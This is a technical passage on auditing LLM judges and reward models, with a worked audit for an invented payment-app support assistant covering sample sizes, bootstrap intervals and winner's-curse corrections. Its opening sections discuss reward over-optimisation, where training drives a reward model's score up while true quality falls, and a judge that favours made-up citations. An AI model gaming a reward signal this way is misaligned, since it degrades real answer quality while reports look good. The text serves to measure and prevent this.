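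High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match. The best reward model also depended on the model being trained, since one that separates a weak model's answers may hardly separate a stronger model's. General benchmarks can't show this dependence because they give each reward model the same score regardless of which model it will train.

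None of this applies to best-of-n selection, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for selection.

### Why a fixed audit expires

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how over-optimisation usually proceeds in training. The reward model's score keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it rises at first and then often falls. Researchers usually study this with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the training data for a smaller reward model, and both then score the model being trained, so researchers can see when their scores diverge.

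Suppose a judge orders 85% of ordinary pairs correctly in an audit, but always prefers an answer with a made-up citation to a better answer without one. Training a model on the judge's scores would make answers with made-up citations more common.

| Answers with a made-up citation | Pairs with exactly one such answer | Judge's accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 82% |
| 10% | 18% | 70% |
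| 40% | 48% | 44% |

An audit done before training would have correctly given 82%, but the model no longer writes the same answers. Best-of-n selection can also favour made-up citations, but it doesn't make the model produce more of them, so a matched audit remains valid until the model, its settings or its traffic change.

In two recent papers, reward models or judges with similar scores before training led to different outcomes. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-n selection, but two of them soon made the model being trained worse during PPO. *R-Align* (2026) compares two LLM judges with similar results on three benchmarks. Training with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving the model, while with RRM-32B its performance collapsed even as the judge's scores rose. These few cases are enough to show that similar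 scores on a fixed set do not guarantee similar results in training.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat over-optimisation as a mismatch between the answers a reward model learned from and those it later scores. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model during training on the old labelled pairs, with more weight on pairs that the current model is likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the original model and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight of a pair of answers $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$ is

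$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a \mid x)\,\pi_i(b \mid x)}{\pi_1(a \mid x)\,\pi_1(b \mid x)}$$

On a summarization task with Pythia 1B, the gold reward model preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries 63% of the time with ordinary PPO, 71% after one retraining and 74% after two. Much of this gain comes from another change in the method, which penalizes the model for moving away from its most recent version instead of the original. In a separate run, that change alone raised the rate from 60% to 68%, and one retraining added only about one more point.

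The weights are too extreme for an auditor to reuse old labels in the same way. A few pairs can outweigh all the others, so Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a billion times more likely counts only about 2% more than one whose probability hasn't changed. This may be enough to improve training, but an audit with such weights would still mostly measure accuracy on the old answers.

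The auditor therefore needs fresh labels on answers from the current model. Some should be for the highest-scoring answers, because *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that average scores on held-out prompts can miss errors there, where they affect training most. Labelling 200 new random pairs at each checkpoint measures accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. In the example, this would reveal the fall from 82% to 70% when only a tenth of the answers contained a made-up citation.

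## Building a matched audit set step by step

This section uses an invented case. A company runs a support assistant for a payment app. For each customer question, one model writes eight answers and an LLM judge scores each from 0 to 100. The customer receives the highest-scoring answer. The company wants to know whether the judge is worth its cost.

### Write down the decision

Before collecting any data, the company writes down what it will do for each possible result. Its fallback is to send a single answer without using a judge. Seven extra answers and eight judge calls per question cost money, so the company decides that they must raise average quality by at least 3 points out of 100. It will keep the judge if the whole 95% interval for the gain lies above 3, and otherwise return to single answers.

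The company has to measure the fallback too, because it may beat the judge. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge chose among four answers to each of 30 questions. Its picks were right on 3 questions, the first answer on 4 and a majority vote on 6. These differences are too small to prove that the judge did harm, but without measuring the two alternatives, an auditor would not have known to ask whether it did.

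### Collect the prompts, answers and scores

The company draws 500 questions at random from the last four weeks of logs. It uses 100 to adjust the judge's instructions and keeps the other 400 for the audit. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns that rewording the instructions after looking at even a few disagreements fits the judge to those examples, so they can no longer be used to measure its errors.

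NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, also requires separate sets. It suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. For this company, that split would leave only 100 to 150 questions for the audit, which is too few for a precise result.

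The logs contain all eight answers that the deployed model wrote to each question with its usual settings. Before the full scoring run, a trial on five questions catches mistakes such as cut-off answers or missing scores. The deployed judge then scores all 3,200 answers exactly as it does in use.

### Label the answers

A support specialist rates all eight answers to a question from 0 to 100, in random order and without seeing the judge's scores. The 400 questions need $400 \times 8 = 3{,}200$ labels, which take about 107 hours at two minutes each. A second specialist rates the answers to 100 of the questions again, which adds 800 labels and shows how closely the specialists agree.

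Brocai and Becker point out that ratings may differ from what an evaluator cares about. In one of their collections, teachers rated how easy texts were to understand, but nobody tested whether pupils understood them. Similarly, specialists may like an answer that leaves the customer's problem unsolved. The company could check whether customers who received highly rated answers wrote back less often.

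The number of questions largely determines how precise the audit is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a share $p$ measured on $m$ independent questions as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. If the judge picks the best answer to 40% of the 400 questions, the 95% margin is

$$\pm\, 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{400}} = \pm\, 4.8 \text{ points}$$

The next table extends this to other sizes. The last column scales the interval from Landesberg's main benchmark, so it is only a rough guide for other material.

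| Questions | Labels for eight answers each | Margin for a top-1 accuracy of 40% | Rough margin for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | ±9.6 points | ±16 points |
| 200 | 1,600 | ±6.8 points | ±11 points |
| 400 | 3,200 | ±4.8 points | ±8 points |
| 1,600 | 12,800 | ±2.4 points | ±4 points |

The company should also check that 400 questions are enough for its own decision. Suppose it estimates from a small pilot that the gain from using the judge has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. With 400 questions, the margin for the average gain is about ±1 point. A judge with a true gain of 4.4 points would then have an 80% chance of passing the 3-point test. The company would need about 3,100 questions to give a judge with a true gain of 3.5 points the same chance.

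Rating more questions usually improves the estimate of the gain more than rating the same answers twice. Miller splits the variance of an average score into one part from the choice of questions and another from random variation in each score. Suppose that for the gain these parts are 60 and 40, and that the 40 comes entirely from rating errors. Two ratings for each of 400 questions give a variance of $(60 + 20)/400 = 0.20$, whereas one rating for each of 800 questions gives $100/800 = 0.125$. Rating a subset twice is still useful, because rating errors make recovery look too low.

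### Score the judge and decide

In the invented results, the eight answers have an average label of 68.0, which estimates the quality of a single answer. The judge's picks average 74.0 and the best answers 78.0. The judge therefore adds 6.0 of a possible 10.0 points, a recovery of 60%. It finds the best answer 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

The interval for the gain runs from 5.0 to 7.0 points. All of it is above 3, so the company keeps the judge, provided the check for gross failures described below finds nothing alarming.

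### Resample whole prompts

The company calculates these intervals with the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. It draws 400 questions at random from the audit set, allowing repeats, and keeps each question's eight answers together, along with their scores and labels. It then recalculates every measure, repeats this 1,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Landesberg used the same method, also with 1,000 resamples.

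Drawing single answers instead would break up the pools, so that some would lose their best candidate. It would also treat the 3,200 answers as independent, although answers to the same question tend to be good or bad together. In Landesberg's main benchmark, 81% of the label variance lay between prompts. With that share and eight answers per question, the variance of the average label is larger than for independent answers by a factor of about

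$$1 + (8 - 1) \times 0.81 = 6.7$$

The 3,200 answers therefore contain about as much information on average quality as 480 independent ones, and an interval calculated as if all 3,200 were independent would be 2.6 times too narrow. Miller found a similar effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

Questions can also come in groups. If 30 of the 400 concern the same outage, the company should resample them as one unit. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates intervals for grouped and paired data.

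### Label only some of the prompts

Judge scores are much cheaper than human labels, so the company could have the judge score 2,000 questions and label a random 400 of them. A statistical model, fitted on other labelled questions, predicts from the judge's scores how much selection gains on each question. The labelled questions then show how far the predictions are off. With $M$ questions in total, of which a share $\pi$ has labels, the estimated average gain is

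$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_x \left[ \hat g_x + \frac{R_x}{\pi}\,(g_x - \hat g_x) \right]$$

where $\hat g_x$ is the predicted gain on question $x$, $g_x$ is the gain according to the labels, and $R_x$ is 1 for labelled questions and 0 for the rest. Suppose the predictions average 5.4 points over all 2,000 questions and 5.6 over the 400 labelled ones, where the actual gain averages 6.0. The predictions are 0.4 too low on the labelled questions, so the estimate is $5.4 + 0.4 = 5.8$. The company estimates the possible gain in the same way and divides the first figure by the second to get recovery. Poor predictions make the interval wider but don't bias the two estimates, as long as the company chooses the labelled questions at random.

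Landesberg tested this method on the main benchmark of 5,000 prompts.

| Share of prompts with labels | Estimated recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.0% | 18.8–23.2% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 17.0–23.0% |
| 25% | 22.2% | 18.1–26.2% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 17.3–29.1% |

The estimate based on a tenth of the labels is close to the full result, but its interval is almost three times as wide. Most of its precision comes from the roughly 500 labelled prompts, which alone would give a margin of about $2.2 \times \sqrt{5000/500} = 7.0$ points. Adding the scores for the other 4,500 prompts reduced the margin to 5.9 points, the same improvement as labelling about 200 more prompts.

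As with the model labels discussed earlier, the saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between predicted and actual values. With $N$ questions in total, $n$ labelled ones are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

fully labelled ones. Kim gives an example with $\rho^2 = 0.7$, in which an evaluator wants the precision of 200 human ratings. Kim calculates that 65 human ratings are enough if an LLM rates 2,000 items, or 100 if it rates 400. Arawjo found that the savings become useful at a $\rho^2$ of about 0.4 and are negligible below 0.2. Landesberg's result with 10% of the labels implies a value of about 0.3.

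Kim's example is about average ratings. Predicting the gain from selection requires distinguishing between answers to the same prompt. A judge with a high global correlation may therefore save many labels when estimating average quality but few when auditing selection.

Landesberg got less precise estimates by labelling prompts on which the judge's top two scores were close than by choosing prompts at random. One reason is that the top two scores were nearly always equal, so the margin between them distinguished hardly any prompts. The other is that a mistake doesn't necessarily lose more points when the margin is small. Suppose the judge is wrong on 60% of prompts with a small margin and loses 5 points each time, and is wrong on 40% of those with a large margin but loses 7.5 points. The expected loss is 3 points in both groups. Landesberg found almost no correlation (−0.03) between margin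 and loss. The answers also differed slightly more in quality on prompts with larger margins, so those prompts needed more labels.

*Metric Match* (2026) uses labels from models to choose a subset that represents the whole set well. On average, it needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random choice to reach a given error. But it estimates correlations between judges and people, not recovery, and its advantage depends on the models' labels ordering subsets in the same way as human labels. Until someone tests the method on recovery, random choice is safer.

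### Check for gross failures separately

The pools for the 400 questions may contain few terrible answers, so the company adds a second set. It searches customer complaints for 100 answers that should never reach anyone, such as one that asks for a password or invents a refund rule. Each replaces a random answer in a pool of eight from the same model. The judge fails if it picks the terrible answer. This check follows Brocai and Becker's advice to look at widely separated pairs, although their argument covers only pairwise judging.

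In the invented results, the judge fails in 2 of the 100 pools. The usual formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a failure rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. If the judge had never failed, the usual formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would still reach 3.7%.

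A 2% failure rate means that the judge picks a terrible answer in 2% of the pools that contain one, not for 2% of all customers. If 1% of the model's answers are terrible, about 7.7% of pools contain at least one, so the judge sends a terrible answer to about $0.077 \times 0.02 = 0.15\%$ of customers. Without a judge, 1% would receive one. The judge is worse than no judge only if it fails in more than about 13% of the pools that contain a terrible answer, and the whole interval for its failure rate is below that.

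The company reports this result separately so that it does not inflate recovery.

### Correct the winner's score

The labels apply to the answers, so the company can test other judges on the same 400 questions without new labels. But the winning judge's score will probably be too high, because a judge can come first partly by luck.

Suppose five judges all have a true top-1 accuracy of 40%. With 400 questions, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, so the winner scores almost 43% on average. With 20 equally good judges, the winner averages between 44% and 45%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because some questions are hard for every judge, the average overestimate for five judges falls from 2.8 points to 2.0.

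In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in 14 rankings of language models. They ranked the models on half of the tasks, then scored them again on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.4 percentage points on average, and a statistical correction reduced this to 0.7. The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

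Rewording one judge's instructions many times and keeping the best version has the same effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured this effect for text classification instructions. With 100 versions and 100 test items, the winner's measured accuracy was up to 8.8 percentage points too high. The versions made such similar errors that more than 100 behaved like two or three independent ones. Correcting the score as if they were all independent was worse than not correcting it.

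With a held-out set, the company doesn't need to estimate the excess. It randomly splits its 400 questions in half, chooses the judge on one half and reports that judge's score on the other. If the winner scores 44% on the first half and 39% on the second, the company reports 39%, with a margin of ±6.8 points. It shouldn't then switch to the runner-up because that judge did better on the second half. Both halves would then have been used to choose the judge, and the reported score would again tend to be too high.

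To see whether one judge is really better than another, the company should compare them question by question. If $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two scores and $c$ is the correlation between the judges' results across questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,c\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If two judges are each about 40% accurate on the same 400 questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is ±4.8 percentage points. If each judge answered a separate set of 400 questions, the margin would be ±6.8 points.

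### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to see what the result covers. NAAIMES recommends recording model versions, settings and providers, and keeping the judge's full logs. Arawjo's checklist also includes how the evaluator sampled the items and adjusted the judge, and how well the human raters agreed.

| Item | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the judge if it adds more than 3 points to a single answer |
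| Prompts | 400 random questions from four weeks of logs; 100 others for adjusting the judge |
| Candidates | Eight logged answers per question; model version, instructions and sampling settings |
| Judge | Version and instructions; one call per answer; random choice among ties |
| Labels | One specialist per pool; a second specialist for 100 pools, with their rate of agreement |
| Gain over a single answer | 6.0 points (5.0–7.0) |
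| Top-1 accuracy | 40% (35–45%); 12.5% by chance |
| Recovery | 60% (52–68%) |
| Within-prompt correlation and tie rate | 0.58 and 20% |
| Gross failures, separate set | 2 of 100 (0.6–7.0%) |
| Judges compared | One, so no correction for choosing a winner |

### A cheaper version for a small team

A team that can't spend 107 hours on labels can test only whether the judge's picks beat the fallback. It draws 100 questions from its logs and shows a person two answers to each, the judge's pick and the first of the eight answers, in random order and without saying which is which. In about 12 cases the two will be the same, which leaves 88 comparisons, or about six hours of work at four minutes each.

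Suppose the person prefers the judge's pick 50 times and the first answer 28 times, and finds them about equal 10 times. The judge's pick wins 64% of the comparisons that have a winner, with a Wilson interval from 53% to 74%, so the judge probably helps. But the team does not learn how large the improvement is or how much better another judge could do, so it can't apply a rule like the company's 3-point minimum.

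The team should avoid bootstrap intervals for a set this small, because most of them were too narrow in Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 items. The team should also compare only a few judges. When Arawjo tested eight prompts for a small model, choosing the one that scored highest on 20 items meant missing a better one 43% of the time.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or version being compared when a stronger model labels the answers and people correct its bias, as described earlier. Arawjo provides no estimates for fewer than 15 labels. The correction is necessary even if the model and the people seem to agree well. In a simulated example, scores from a model that favoured long answers showed no difference between a wordy and a plain version of a product, although the model's agreement with human ratings was 0.83 out of a maximum of 1. Correcting the scores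 with 15 human labels per version put the plain version ahead by 1.4 points out of 25.

### When to repeat the audit

| Change | What the company can reuse | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New judge or new instructions for it | Questions, answers and labels | New judge scores |
| New answering model or sampling settings | Questions | New answers, scores and labels |
| More of a known kind of question | Everything, with new weights | More labels if that kind is rare in the old set |
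| New kinds of question | The old results for the old kinds | New questions, answers, scores and labels |
| Fewer than eight answers | Everything, with a pointwise judge | Only a new calculation |
| More than eight answers | Questions, answers and labels | Extra answers with scores and labels |

Some changes happen without the company's knowledge. NAAIMES warns that a commercial provider may alter how it runs a model, which can change the model's behaviour. To detect such changes, the company can have the judge score the same 50 pools every week. Results normally vary somewhat even at the most deterministic setting, but a lasting shift in the scores or the tie rate is a reason to rerun the judge on the whole audit set.

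If a company chose its current judge for its high score on a set of questions, reusing those questions to test a new judge favours the current one. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) analyses this situation for language models. The current model's score includes some luck from the first contest, so a replacement has to be better by more than that luck to score higher. This makes a needless switch less likely but can hide a real improvement. The company gets this protection only if it settles on the replacement without looking at the old questions. If it has tuned the new judge on them, it needs new questions for a fair comparison.
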